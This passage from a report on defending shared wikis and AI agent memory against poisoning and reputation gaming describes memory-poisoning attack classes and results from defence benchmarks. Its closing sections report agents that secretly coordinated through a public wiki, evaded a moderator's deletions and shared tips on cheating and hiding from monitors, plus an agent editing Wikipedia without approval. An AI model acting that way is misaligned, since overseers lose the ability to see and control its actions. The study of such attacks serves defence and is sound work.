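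The full score did help to distinguish bad edits from good ones that editors undid for other reasons, for example because the news had changed. Seven volunteers rated 680 edits from Italian Wikipedia and judged 66% of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors to be bad, compared with 16% of the short-lived edits by other authors.

### From authors to words

Readers deciding whether to believe a sentence may not know its author. *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content* (Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2008) therefore assigns trust to individual words based on author reputation. The accompanying software, WikiTrust, displays low-trust words on an orange background and trusted words on white.

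A new word's trust starts at a small fraction of its author's reputation. Whenever another editor changes the page but leaves the word in place, the software counts this as mild approval and raises the word's trust. In de Alfaro and colleagues' version, a word with trust $t$ gains $k(r-t)$ from an editor with a higher reputation $r$. If $k$ were 0.2, three editors with a reputation of 10 would raise a word's trust from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9. No editor can raise a word's trust above their own reputation. The software also stores the last three people who raised each word's trust and doesn't let them raise it again, so high trust requires several different editors.

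In one example, an edit changed the Danish prime minister's name from Fogh to Fjogh, which contains the Danish word for a fool. A reader could easily miss the extra letter, but WikiTrust turned the name orange. It also marks the edges of a deletion in orange, and it stores the trust of deleted text so that a vandal who blanks a page can't erase the trust its words had built up.

Adler and colleagues tested this on 1,000 articles from English Wikipedia. Text in the lower half of the trust range made up 3.4% of all text but 66% of the text that the next edit deleted. This text had a 33% chance of being deleted by the next edit, compared with 1.9% for text in general.

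The test measured only whether words lasted, since checking whether they were true would have taken a great deal of human work. A false statement also turns white if several respected editors overlook it. On a shop's wiki, the false "90" would start out orange, which is useful, but the color would fade as colleagues with good records edited other parts of the page.

### Why WikiTrust never became part of Wikipedia

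In August 2009, Wikipedia seemed close to adopting WikiTrust, though there was no fixed timetable. *WikiTrust, Azerbaijan-Armenia edit wars* (Ross and Hiding, 2009) quotes Wikimedia's Brion Vibber as saying that staff had been planning a test since April. His colleague Erik Möller called the text colouring "the most controversial part" and said it would be off by default. He wanted the software mainly for finding out who wrote a given passage and for choosing a good recent version of each page for offline copies. Wikimedia's first priority was a different system, which checked edits before most readers saw them. According to Dark Reading's *Wikipedia Considers Coloring Untested Text* (2009), even the date of a trial was still under discussion.

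The developers released WikiTrust as a Firefox extension instead. In *Reputation Systems For Open Collaboration* (2011), they regret delaying the public release to protect the software against manipulation. No user or outside researcher had complained about its vulnerability to manipulation, and the developers suspect that an earlier release would have done better. They were also surprised by how much contributors cared about the formula, even though WikiTrust hid personal scores to avoid changing how people treated each other on Wikipedia.

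WikiTrust was also hard to maintain. According to its later project page, being written in OCaml made it hard for others to contribute to, and the old software analysed whole Wikipedias at a time. Its server was offline by 2017.

Nobody seems to have made a single decision to reject WikiTrust, and none of these accounts gives poor predictions as a reason for the outcome. Controversy, competing priorities and a small team that others couldn't easily join are enough to explain it. A company would face fewer of these obstacles because its store is small, it doesn't need a community's consent, and its software can use a score without displaying it. But the developers' experience suggests that staff will still want to know how the company scores them.

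### Many accounts, one person

The reason for the delay was that the 2007 algorithm was easy to cheat with a Sybil attack. An attacker could damage a page from a throwaway account and repair it from a main account, which gained reputation as later editors kept the repair. The attacker could also use other accounts to edit a page after the main account and leave its contribution alone, which the software counted as approval.

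Under the paper's settings, a newcomer who adds a ten-word sentence rises out of the bottom fifth of the reputation scale as soon as one other newcomer edits the page and keeps the sentence, so an attacker needs only two new accounts to do this.

Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye (2008), in *Robust Content-Driven Reputation*, put a cap on what an author can gain. The software compares an edit with an earlier and a later version, and the gain can't lift its author above the less reputable of those two versions' authors:

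$$r_j^{\text{new}}=\max\big(r_j,\ \min(r_i,\ r_k,\ r_j+\text{gain})\big)$$

Here $r_i$, $r_j$ and $r_k$ are the reputations of the three versions' authors. If none of an attacker's accounts has a reputation above 5, they can't raise each other above 5. To get higher, an account has to make edits that people with higher reputations keep.

Everyone on a new wiki starts with a reputation of zero, and the cap would keep them there. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore lifted it for edits that last a set time without a negative judgement. They proved that a group of accounts with reputations below some level $r$ still can't rise above $r$ without doing useful work, meaning changes that agree with what more reputable editors do. The proof assumes that editors with a reputation of at least $r$ edit or check every page at intervals shorter than the set time. They also changed the scoring so that splitting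 one edit into many small ones earns nothing extra in practice.

These protections hardly affected the predictions. On 100,000 articles from French Wikipedia, with the set time at one day, precision fell from 31.7% to 31.5% and recall stayed at 93.1%. The test used old edits by people who didn't know the rules, and the team had not yet tried the system on a large live wiki.

Daily checks of every page are a demanding requirement, since even a popular page like "Message" can go weeks without an edit. A trusted editor who examines a page and finds nothing to change satisfies the condition, but someone who only reads it does not. If nobody examines a page, an attacker's accounts can wait a day until the cap lifts and then approve each other's work.

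A better formula alone can't solve this problem. *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation system can resist Sybil attacks. A symmetric system computes scores only from the pattern of who supports whom, without favouring any particular account. An attacker can copy the entire network using fake accounts, and the system must then give the copy of the most respected user the same score as the original.

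Systems that measure trust outward from a known starting point can avoid this result. WikiTrust partly did this by using time, since fake accounts created today start with less reputation than editors who earned theirs earlier. A company can name the first trusted accounts and tie each new account to an employee. If one employee can start a hundred agents, they should all share that employee's reputation, because giving each agent its own would recreate the problem.

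### Starting again after a ban

A banned author can register under a new name. Adler and de Alfaro start all newcomers near the bottom of the scale, because offenders would gain by doing so if the starting score were any higher. An honest newcomer therefore starts with the same low score as a banned vandal who has returned, which is one reason why more than three-quarters of the edits by low-reputation registered authors were not short-lived.

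Better identity checks reduce this problem. The WikiTrust developers contrast Wikipedia with Google Maps, where users have more stable identities. In 2009 they built Crowdsensus for Google Maps to judge users' corrections to business listings. It estimates a business's correct phone number and each user's accuracy, using each estimate to refine the other. This works because a business usually has one right phone number, whereas an encyclopedia article never reaches a final form. Many entries that agents use, such as prices and return periods, are more like phone numbers. But the method needs several people to report the same fact independently, and a private knowledge base may have only one report of each fact.

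Agents also make it less clear what counts as a new identity. If every session gets a new account, all authors are newcomers and the score is useless. If the account stays the same when the operator installs a new model, the new model inherits a reputation based on the old model's edits. A reasonable compromise would be to attach the score to the operator and lower it after each model change until enough of the new model's edits have passed inspection.

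### Reputation gaming on Stack Overflow

Once a score brings privileges, some people will try to inflate it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, awards points mainly for other users' votes, and users with more points get more of the moderators' tools. For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues studied 1,697 posts from the sites where users discuss how Stack Overflow and its sister sites run, and found six kinds of manipulation. Four raised the cheater's own score, and the other two targeted another user with hostile votes or requests to close their posts.

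Voting rings, in which friends or duplicate accounts vote for each other, came up most often, but this is weak evidence that they were the most common trick because the researchers found the posts by searching for "voting ring". Users complained about another trick, closer to wiki editing, in which people made tiny, pointless changes to others' posts to collect the two points the site gave for each accepted edit.

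The researchers then wrote programs to find suspicious users from public data. One program looked for small groups whose members mostly answered each other, often very quickly or with every answer accepted. Another looked for sudden jumps in a user's score. Stack Overflow had itself removed points from about 60–80% of the users the programs flagged. But it had often penalised only one or two members of a suspicious group, and many users who had lost points several times were still active.

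Points on Stack Overflow come from votes, which take one click, so the site is easier to cheat than a system based on surviving edits. An agent store can easily end up with the same weakness if it credits an agent whenever another agent marks its entry as useful. Someone who controls two agents can then set up a voting ring and run it continuously with a script.

### An agent that turns bad

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a trust score to each agent that shares a memory on one user's computer. The system records which agent wrote each entry. An agent's score rises when its entries prove useful and falls when they contradict other entries, when its content gets flagged, or when it writes in sudden bursts. An agent with a score below 0.3 can no longer write or delete.

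In the tests, Bhardwaj computed the score as

$$\text{trust}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ grows with good evidence and $\beta$ with bad. They start at 2 and 1, which gives a new agent a score of 0.67. After 200 simulated operations, honest agents had an average score of 0.945, and an agent that was hostile from the start had 0.048. Another agent behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for the next 100. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, a loss of 72%.

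The 72% doesn't measure how much poison the agent wrote before the system blocked it, and the paper doesn't report when the score fell to 0.3. We can estimate when it did by assuming that every good operation added the same amount to $\alpha$ and every bad one the same amount to $\beta$. A score of 0.902 with $\beta$ still at 1 means $\alpha$ was about 9.2. For the score to fall to 0.3, $\beta$ had to reach about 21.5, and by the end of the test it was about 27.8. The score therefore fell to 0.3 after about 77 of the 100 bad writes.

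The same assumptions show what a longer period of good behaviour would buy.

| Good operations first | Bad writes before the block |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 14 |
| 100 | about 77 |
| 1,000 | about 640 |

Under another scoring rule in the paper, agents start at 1.0 and lose up to 0.02 for each contradictory write, with smaller steps as their history grows. If the score can't rise above 1.0, this rule allows about 84 contradictory writes after 100 good signals, so the choice of formula makes little difference here.

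If the agent writes one bad entry an hour and other agents read each entry once an hour, there will have been about 2,900 poisoned reads by the 77th bad write. The block stops new writes but leaves the 77 entries in the store, so the operator still has to find and remove them.

The system would hardly hinder an attacker with one specific goal. A single bad write after 100 good operations lowers the score from 0.90 to about 0.88, and only if the system recognises the write as bad. A false statement on a subject that no other entry covers contradicts nothing, and the system may even reward it as consistent behaviour.

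Operators can limit how much credit an agent accumulates, or give old evidence less weight. Adler and de Alfaro capped reputation so that prolific editors would not become nearly immune to criticism. With less credit, a hostile agent can make fewer bad writes before the system blocks it, but an honest agent can also make fewer mistakes. Operators can also keep separate scores for different kinds of work, so that an agent can't earn the right to change return periods by tidying up meeting notes.

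None of these measures stops the first bad write, because a score can fall only after there is evidence of a bad edit. Even an honest agent with an excellent record may read a hostile web page and copy its contents into the store under its own name. We can infer something about a person's intentions from their past edits, but an agent's record is little help in predicting whether the next page it reads will be hostile. A low score is therefore a good reason to check a write, but important changes need checking even when the author's score is high.

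### Entries that nobody edits again

All of the Wikipedia results depend on people continuing to edit a page. The French pages in Adler and de Alfaro's study had an average of nine versions each, and the Italian pages had fewer than five. The test of word trust used only articles with at least 200 revisions. In many agent memories, nobody ever edits an entry, so there is no later version $k$ to put in the formula and the entry's author's score never changes.

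Adler and colleagues found that basing trust in Wikipedia text on the number of revisions it had survived, instead of on author reputation, was easy to attack and gave worse results. Trusting text that has stood for a set time, such as a month, has the further problem that some pages change daily and others hardly ever.

Survival is evidence only if somebody had a real chance of noticing the error. Suppose that 5% of new entries are false, that each later editor has a chance $p$ of removing a false entry, and that nobody removes true ones. After $n$ editors have left an entry alone, the chance that it is false is

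$$\frac{0.05\,(1-p)^n}{0.05\,(1-p)^n+0.95}$$

Suppose an entry has a 5% chance of being false, and three later editors leave it unchanged. If each editor knows the subject and catches half of all false entries, the chance that the entry is false drops to about 0.7%. If each came to change something else and catches only one false entry in 50, the chance drops only to about 4.7%. A system that counts surviving edits gives the author the same credit in both cases.

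Many of Wikipedia's citations of retracted papers stayed up for years, which shows that survival can be a misleading sign of accuracy. Each editor who changed the surrounding text but left such a citation in place would have made it seem more trustworthy. Agents can make this worse if they routinely rewrite pages, for instance to improve the formatting, because each rewrite makes the old facts look approved even though no agent checked them.

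An operator can get better evidence by having someone check a sample of each author's entries against their sources, then computing reputation from the results. Checking 20 entries per author gives only a rough score, because even if all 20 are correct, the author's true error rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). That is still more informative than a thousand entries that nobody has read. The operator can also plant errors to measure how well the checkers catch them, which gives an estimate of $p$.

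### Copies of one model as judges

WikiTrust gives a word high trust only after several different people have left it unchanged. This works because people know different things, so one editor may catch what another misses. Ten agents with separate accounts that run on the same model have the same training, so a false sentence that seems plausible to one will probably seem plausible to the rest.

Suppose each judge misses a certain kind of error 30% of the time. If three judges make independent mistakes, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, all three miss it 30% of the time. To model cases in between, let $\rho$ be the share of cases in which the judges all act as one, $m$ each judge's chance of missing the error, and $n$ the number of judges. The chance that they all miss it is

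$$\rho\,m+(1-\rho)\,m^n$$

With $\rho$ at one half, three judges miss the error 16% of the time, and a hundred judges miss it 15% of the time. Adding copies hardly helps, but a reputation system would count the hundredth approval as further evidence. How much such judges' mistakes overlap in a real store is an open question, and the overlap probably varies with the kind of error. An operator could measure it by planting errors and counting how often the judges miss the same ones.

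The overlap also helps attackers, since wording that deceives one copy will often deceive the others. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that an attack's success depends heavily on the model, so using models from different developers should help. But those models learn from much of the same public text and may share some false beliefs.

Counting approvals by model rather than by account would be safer, so that ten copies of one model count as one judge. The operator should also record what each judge looked at. If two agents on different models both relied on the same hostile web page, they have not confirmed each other's work. An employee who opens the shop's signed returns policy adds evidence that neither agent had.

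## Checking contributions before readers can see them

If a reviewer stops a false entry before publication, no agent reads it. But good entries also have to wait for review, and somebody has to read them all. Wikis have tried several forms of review before publication.

### Protection, pending changes and flagged revisions

Page protection is the strictest tool because the software blocks the edit outright. Under Wikipedia's protection policy, administrators choose a level for each page. Semi-protection blocks edits from anyone who has no account or a very new one, while full protection blocks edits from everyone except administrators. The levels in between require a longer editing record or a special permission. Readers see the current version, and anyone who can't edit the page has to ask someone who can to make the change.

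Wikipedia's pending changes feature lets anyone edit a page but hides edits by new and unregistered users from the general public until a reviewer or administrator accepts them. According to Wikipedia's help page, the public sees the latest accepted version, while logged-in users see the newest version, even if it hasn't been accepted. Operators whose agents read such a wiki should therefore find out which version their agents fetch. If an editor who isn't a reviewer builds on a pending edit, the new edit has to wait too, so one doubtful change can delay good ones made after it.

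Reviewers mostly look for obvious faults. Wikipedia's page on reviewing pending changes lists vandalism, copyright violations, libel, personal attacks and breaches of the rules on writing about living people as reasons to refuse an edit. Reviewers can usually decide on an edit by comparing the versions before and after it, so they could accept a wrong date that looks plausible.

Flagged revisions, or FlaggedRevs, extends the check to a whole wiki. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which edits by trusted users appear at once and everyone else's wait for a volunteer with review rights to approve, revert or correct them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. German Wikipedia automatically trusts account holders after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment. Some wikis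 use a milder mode that helps patrollers but doesn't protect readers, because edits appear immediately and reviewers only mark the ones they have checked.

### What changed on 17 Wikipedias

Many editors feared that such checks would drive newcomers away. To find out, Tran and colleagues compared the 12 months before and after 17 Wikipedias turned on FlaggedRevs. Their model allowed for each wiki's existing trend and estimated how far the monthly figures jumped when the checks began. They measured the jumps in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each wiki's figures usually vary, so that German Wikipedia would not outweigh small editions such as Bosnian. If a figure held steady for 12 months, then dropped and held steady at the lower level for the next 12, the drop would be 2 standard deviations.

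They counted an edit as bad if somebody reverted it.

| Change after the switch, in standard deviations | People without accounts | First-time account holders | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| Bad edits submitted | −0.54 | No clear change | No clear change |
| All edits submitted | −0.63 | No clear change | No clear change |

FlaggedRevs hid a large share of bad edits from readers, but people kept submitting them. The 0.54 drop in these submissions was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests run, so reviewers had about as much to reject as before.

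FlaggedRevs had a small effect on newcomers. Using data on nearly two million of them, the model predicted that without the system, 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits never appeared would return within 60 days. FlaggedRevs lowered that rate by 2%. People without accounts edited less, and the study could have missed other changes smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

The study counted reverts, so it shows that FlaggedRevs hides from readers the errors that editors recognise, but it provides little evidence about poisoning with false facts that reviewers would miss.

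The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations of FlaggedRevs in April 2017, five years before the study appeared, because of technical problems and the staff time needed to configure and maintain the system. Tran and colleagues also found complaints that the software was hard to use and didn't tell editors whether reviewers had accepted their work.

### When the queue grows

The checks work only if reviewers keep up. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline* gives the review queues on four Wikipedias on February 15, 2024, and how long completed reviews took in 2023.

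| Wikipedia | Edits waiting | Median time they had waited | Median time for completed reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 13 minutes |
| German | 6,937 | 9 days | 3 hours 57 minutes |
| Indonesian | 1,011 | 3 years 7 months | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| Russian | 372,266 | 1 year 9 months | 4 hours 35 minutes |

The last column leaves out every edit that nobody had reviewed, which makes Russian Wikipedia look almost as quick as German Wikipedia. Russian Wikipedia's reviewers completed about 959 reviews a day in 2023. At that rate, they would need 388 days to clear the queue even if no new edits arrived. English Wikipedia has a tiny queue because it uses pending changes on relatively few articles.

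On German Wikipedia, edits by people who were not logged in waited a median of 29 minutes for review but an average of nearly 27 hours, and one in 20 waited more than three and a half days (*Page review statistics*, 2024). These delays occurred even though 22,025 people were entitled to review edits.

At five minutes per check, a company whose agents make 1,000 writes a week would need about 83 hours a week to check them all, which is roughly the work of two full-time employees. Doubling the number of agents could immediately double that work. Finnish Wikipedia already uses a bot to handle its review backlog, and the bot's developers plan to add language models that analyse edits, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Rewriting PendingChangesBot from PHP to Python*.

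Automated reviewers are fast, but they can stop altogether. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's language model, used to decide on a typical suggested edit in about three minutes. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) found no decisions after late April and 13,002 suggestions stuck in review. The articles it checked had also stopped changing. A stalled review process blocks corrections to existing errors as well as new poison. Operators should therefore set an alert for when the oldest pending entry has waited too long, and let anyone with the right permission restore an approved version without a second review.

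### Four ways into an agent's memory

On a wiki, every edit goes through the "save" button. Agents can write to memory in less visible ways. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four write channels:

- **Explicit instruction.** Text that the agent reads tells it to remember something, and it does.
- **Standing policy.** The developer's system prompt tells the agent to save relevant information, and the model decides what qualifies.
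- **Compaction.** When the conversation gets too long or ends, the agent summarises it and stores the summary.
- **Experience.** After finishing a task, the agent saves the steps as a procedure to reuse.

The researchers built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks in six classes. They placed hostile content in material such as web pages, emails and files, let an agent work with that material, and then inspected the agent's memory. In a later session, they asked a related question to see whether the stored entry affected the answer. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

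The "stored" columns give the share of attacks that reached memory. The last two columns give that share multiplied by the share of stored entries that changed the agent's later behaviour.

| Attack class | Channel | Stored, OpenClaw | Stored, HERMES | Stored and used, OpenClaw | Stored and used, HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18% | 43% | 8% | 37% |
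| Command that waits for a routine reply from the user | Explicit instruction | 68% | 76% | 9% | 70% |
| Repeated claim that seems important | Compaction | 45% | 85% | 5% | 59% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | Standing policy | 8% | 65% | 0.5% | 27% |
| Invented record of a past success | Standing policy | 32% | 73% | 4% | 26% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | Experience | Not applicable | 58% | Not applicable | 36% |

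The two agents used the same model, so the large differences between them come from their design. HERMES saves more freely, compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters, and loads stored memories into every new session. OpenClaw saves less and looks in its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Limiting what agents save is therefore an easy first defence, since an entry the agent never writes needs no review.

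The gate should sit between the decision to write and the store, because all four channels pass through that point. A filter on incoming web pages can't inspect a summary that the agent has not yet written, and Karunanidhi's test showed that content filters miss plain false statements. MPBench excluded memories shared by several users. In a shared store, the gate must also cover what users type and what import jobs load.

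*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested checking contributions this way with 360 MPBench attacks. A language model screened entries before storage, after retrieval, or at both points.

| Screening | Attacks that didn't affect the answer | Same, for the worst attack class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% |
| Before storage | 85% | 68% |
| After retrieval | 82% | 65% |
| Both | 89% | 68% |

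Without screening, 60% of attacks worked. The gate before storage alone cut this to 15%, and the gate after retrieval alone cut it to 18%. With both gates, 11% of attacks worked, compared with the roughly 4% expected if the gates' mistakes had been independent. The two gates evidently missed many of the same attacks, much as copies of one model miss the same errors when they judge each other's work.

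As *MemPoison (2026)* points out, a check at write time is also limited because it can compare a new entry with its source and existing memory, but not with entries that arrive later. Several entries that look harmless individually can therefore pass even if they mislead an agent together.

### Holding new entries back

A timed hold hides a new entry from most agents for a set period. Programmers already use holds for software packages, the ready-made code their projects download automatically. *package managers need to cool down (2026)* reports William Woodruff's finding that eight of ten attacks through such packages had a window of less than a week. Waiting seven days before installing a new version would have avoided most of them.

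Waiting has a cost, as *on dependency cooldowns (2025)* objects, because bug fixes and security patches arrive later as well.

Suppose the shop's agents write 1,000 new entries, 10 of which are false. Once released, each entry is read by agents 20 times a day, and a false one normally lasts five days. Without a hold, the false entries cause 1,000 poisoned reads. In the table, reviewers catch eight of the false entries during the hold, and the other two last the usual five days after release.

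| Length of hold | Examination | Poisoned reads avoided | Useful reads missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Reviewers catch 8 of 10 | 800 | 1,650 |
| 1 day | Reviewers catch 8 of 10 | 800 | 19,800 |
| 7 days | Reviewers catch 8 of 10 | 800 | 138,600 |
| 1 day | None | 0 | 19,800 |

Holding new entries for a day before agents can read them makes agents miss about 25 useful reads for every poisoned read avoided, but with a two-hour hold they miss only two for each one avoided. Once reviewers have finished, a longer hold adds only delay. If nobody examines the entries during a one-day hold, the same poisoned reads happen a day later.

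A company that copies the seven-day rule may therefore get less protection than the package figures suggest. Those attacks were discovered because other people installed or scanned the packages. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* calls waiting free-riding, since those who wait depend on others to get hacked first. A company with a private store has no other users to depend on in this way. Even in a public store, the benefit of waiting would shrink as more operators chose to wait.

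The essay's alternative is a central upload queue. The publisher submits a package, and automatic scanners and volunteers examine it before the public receives it. Debian, a free operating system, has long made new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" collection, with exceptions for security fixes. The essay proposes two reviews for Soapstones, a public memory for AI agents. Moderators would look for attacks, and each agent's owner would check that the agent hadn't uploaded secrets, such as passwords.

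Another option is to let a few agents read new entries before the rest do. This slows the damage but doesn't necessarily reduce it. If an error can be found only through complaints, finding it takes about as many reads whether two agents read the entry or all of them do. Early readers help if somebody checks their answers more closely than usual, or if they work on test tasks where a wrong answer harms nobody.

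### The cost when nobody is attacking

Nearly all the entries a defence checks are harmless. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the drawbacks of four memory defences under those conditions. The test ran each defence three times on five long conversations from a public collection, with 255 questions about them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite powered both the agent and the two defences that needed a language model.

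| Defence | Harmless items blocked | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for known attack phrases before storage | 0% | 0% | +0.7 |
| Block text that didn't come from the user | 0% | 0% | +0.8 |
| Model screens each message before storage | 0.4% | 1.5% | +4.7 |
| Model screens each memory after retrieval | 2.2% | 3.0% | +0.6 |
| All four | 0.4% before storage, 1.3% after retrieval | 4.5% | +4.7 |

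None of the defences measurably lowered accuracy, although the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gains in accuracy as a benefit, because blocking one message changes which memories the system extracts afterwards. Accuracy in one conversation changed by nine points even with the source check, which blocked nothing. The check had nothing to block because the data credited every message to the user, so the test provides little evidence of how it would affect accuracy in real use.

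Measuring accuracy also missed a problem with screening after retrieval. That defence withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the withheld memories and found that only two should have been withheld. Another 26 were relevant to the question, though a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases. The screening model judged each short memory without the question or the original message, and could make the same mistake every time that memory was retrieved.

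The overhead of checking entries before storage depends on how much agents write, while the overhead of checking them after retrieval depends on how much agents read. In a shared store where agents read each entry hundreds of times, the gap between 1.5% and 3.0% would probably widen in favour of checking before storage.

Some write filters have larger drawbacks. Goel and colleagues also tested one that enforced users' rules about what the system may remember. It blocked most of the forbidden facts, but the share of permitted facts that the system could recall fell from 100% to 84%. Bhowmik's study included no attacks, so it can't show which of the four defences is worth its drawbacks.

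### Choosing which entries to check

Wikipedia templates are blocks of text or code that many pages reuse, so a bad edit to one spreads to all of those pages. *Protection policy*, from the financial wiki finiki, describes how Wikipedia restricts editing of high-risk templates based on how many pages use them, how visible they are and what they contain.

An agent store can apply the same idea by estimating the net benefit of holding an entry for review:

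$$B = r\,\big[\,b\,c\,T\,h-(1-b)\,H\,v\,\big]-k$$

Here $r$ is the number of reads a day, $b$ is the chance that the entry is false, and $c$ is the chance that a reviewer catches a false entry. $T$ is how many days a false entry would otherwise last, and $H$ is how many days the review delays publication. A poisoned read does harm $h$, a useful read has value $v$, and the review costs $k$.

The bracketed term is the harm avoided minus the value lost to delay. The number of reads doesn't affect which is larger, but it multiplies the difference, and review is worthwhile only if the result exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time.

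The examples below use invented figures. Each review costs $5 and takes two hours. Reviewers catch 80% of false entries, which make up 1% of all entries and would otherwise last five days.

| Entry | Reads a day | Harm of a wrong answer | Value of a right one | Net benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return period | 20 | $30 | $0.50 | $18 |
| Dose of a rarely used drug | 0.1 | $100,000 | $50 | $395 |
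| Staff canteen menu | 20 | $0.50 | $0.10 | −$5 |
| Notice of today's delivery delays | 500 | $1 | $2 | −$68 |

The drug dose is worth checking before publication, even though agents read it only about three times a month. The delivery notice has the most readers, but it's useful only if it appears quickly, so the shop should publish it at once and check it afterwards. The ordinary review after a set number of reads is enough for the canteen menu.

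A new entry has no read count yet, but the operator can estimate one by rerunning last week's questions against the store with the entry included and counting how often it appears in the results. This would also expose an entry worded to match many unrelated questions.

Checking an entry may stop being worthwhile if reviewers fall behind. With these prices, that happens for the return period once an entry waits just under two days. If more entries qualify for review than the staff can read in that time, the shop needs more reviewers or a shorter list of what to check.

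## Moderating a wiki when agents do the editing

In June 2026, AI agents overwhelmed the moderator of DSEWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki about programming that anyone could edit. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents' first posts there, on May 24, were lists of links. The moderator noticed them on June 2 and cleaned them up. Agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week starting June 16.

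The moderator deleted pages one at a time, in alphabetical order. By June 19, agents had noticed the pattern and begun making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ" so that they would be deleted last. One message warned other agents about the deletions and gave the name of a backup page. According to Business Today (2026), agents added about 400 pages a day over five days, and the moderator could remove only about 100 a day. Apart from a short burst on July 1 and 2, the agents posted nothing after June 22, but the cleanup took another five weeks. The moderator spent tens of hours on it.

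Deleting pages did not stop the agents from posting. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the wiki. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who investigated the case, inferred that OpenAI staff had probably found out about the agents and shut them down. The public learned of the incident when the group published its findings on September 4, 103 days after the first posts. OpenAI then confirmed the incident and called it misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions.

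### What the agents were posting

Published counts of the edits differ mainly because they cover different sets of sites. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DSEWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites the researchers examined. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, which is consistent with 17,000. Some reports attribute the larger total to DSEWiki alone, and the 18,000 posts that Wu and colleagues cite probably include some from other sites.

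The agents were working on web research problems that seem to have had a time limit, and they left answers for each other so that more of them could finish in time. They were not trying to mislead readers. Some posts also offered tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors.

The case is therefore a good test of moderation but a poor test of defences against poisoning. The moderator took nine days to notice the first posts, even though almost any new post stands out on an inactive wiki. A wrong number on an existing page would have been much harder to spot. On busy Wikipedias, editors usually take minutes or hours to revert the bad edits they recognise.

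The case shows that agents will use an open store to pass information to other agents, and that they can write much faster than one person can delete. It doesn't show how often a false post would have misled the agents that read it. The researchers published the edits, so somebody could compare the posted answers with the correct ones and look for errors that later posts repeated. But measuring how many agents an error misled would also require a record of which posts each agent had read, and the edits show only what agents wrote.

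### Wikimedia's search of its own sites

Reports of agents misusing other websites led the Wikimedia Foundation to check its own. It announced the results in a statement on October 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes much of the statement, which describes activity by agents that the foundation believes OpenAI operated.

Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where people practise editing, and none were on pages that general readers would see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation called these potentially malicious and thought the agents had intended to misuse the tool. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a note-taking service that the foundation hosts. Others wrote notes there about their tasks. The foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate or had compromised any of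 its data.

Agents caused more visible trouble by reading than by writing. They made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI said it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). But *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes the company as saying that its investigation had not established any effect on Wikimedia's services in May.

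For moderators, the most important part of the statement may be about attribution. The foundation was concerned about how difficult it had been to investigate the activity and identify who was behind it, even though it has security staff and detailed logs. On DSEWiki, the researchers had unusually good clues. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and 98.5% of the suspected edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses. Neither clue alone would establish who was behind the edits, since anyone can choose such a name or rent a server from Microsoft.

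Other sites have had less evidence to work with. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were only a few posts, and much of the activity was unconfirmed. On most of the newly found sites, the volunteers could read what the agents had written but could not tell which company had run the agents.

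### Bot approval and the 2026 ban on model-written text

Wikipedia has long allowed automated editing if the operator discloses the bot and the community approves it. Editors can then examine a bot's purpose before it makes thousands of edits, and they know whom to contact if it goes wrong. Nobody had sought approval for the agents that Wikimedia found.

Wikipedia editors applied the same rule in early March 2026, when they indefinitely blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist for running unapproved bot scripts (Gizmodo, *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, 2026). Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial software firm, thought that Wikipedia lacked some important material and that the agent could add it. According to a post on the agent's blog, it had spent weeks choosing articles and editing them without human approval.

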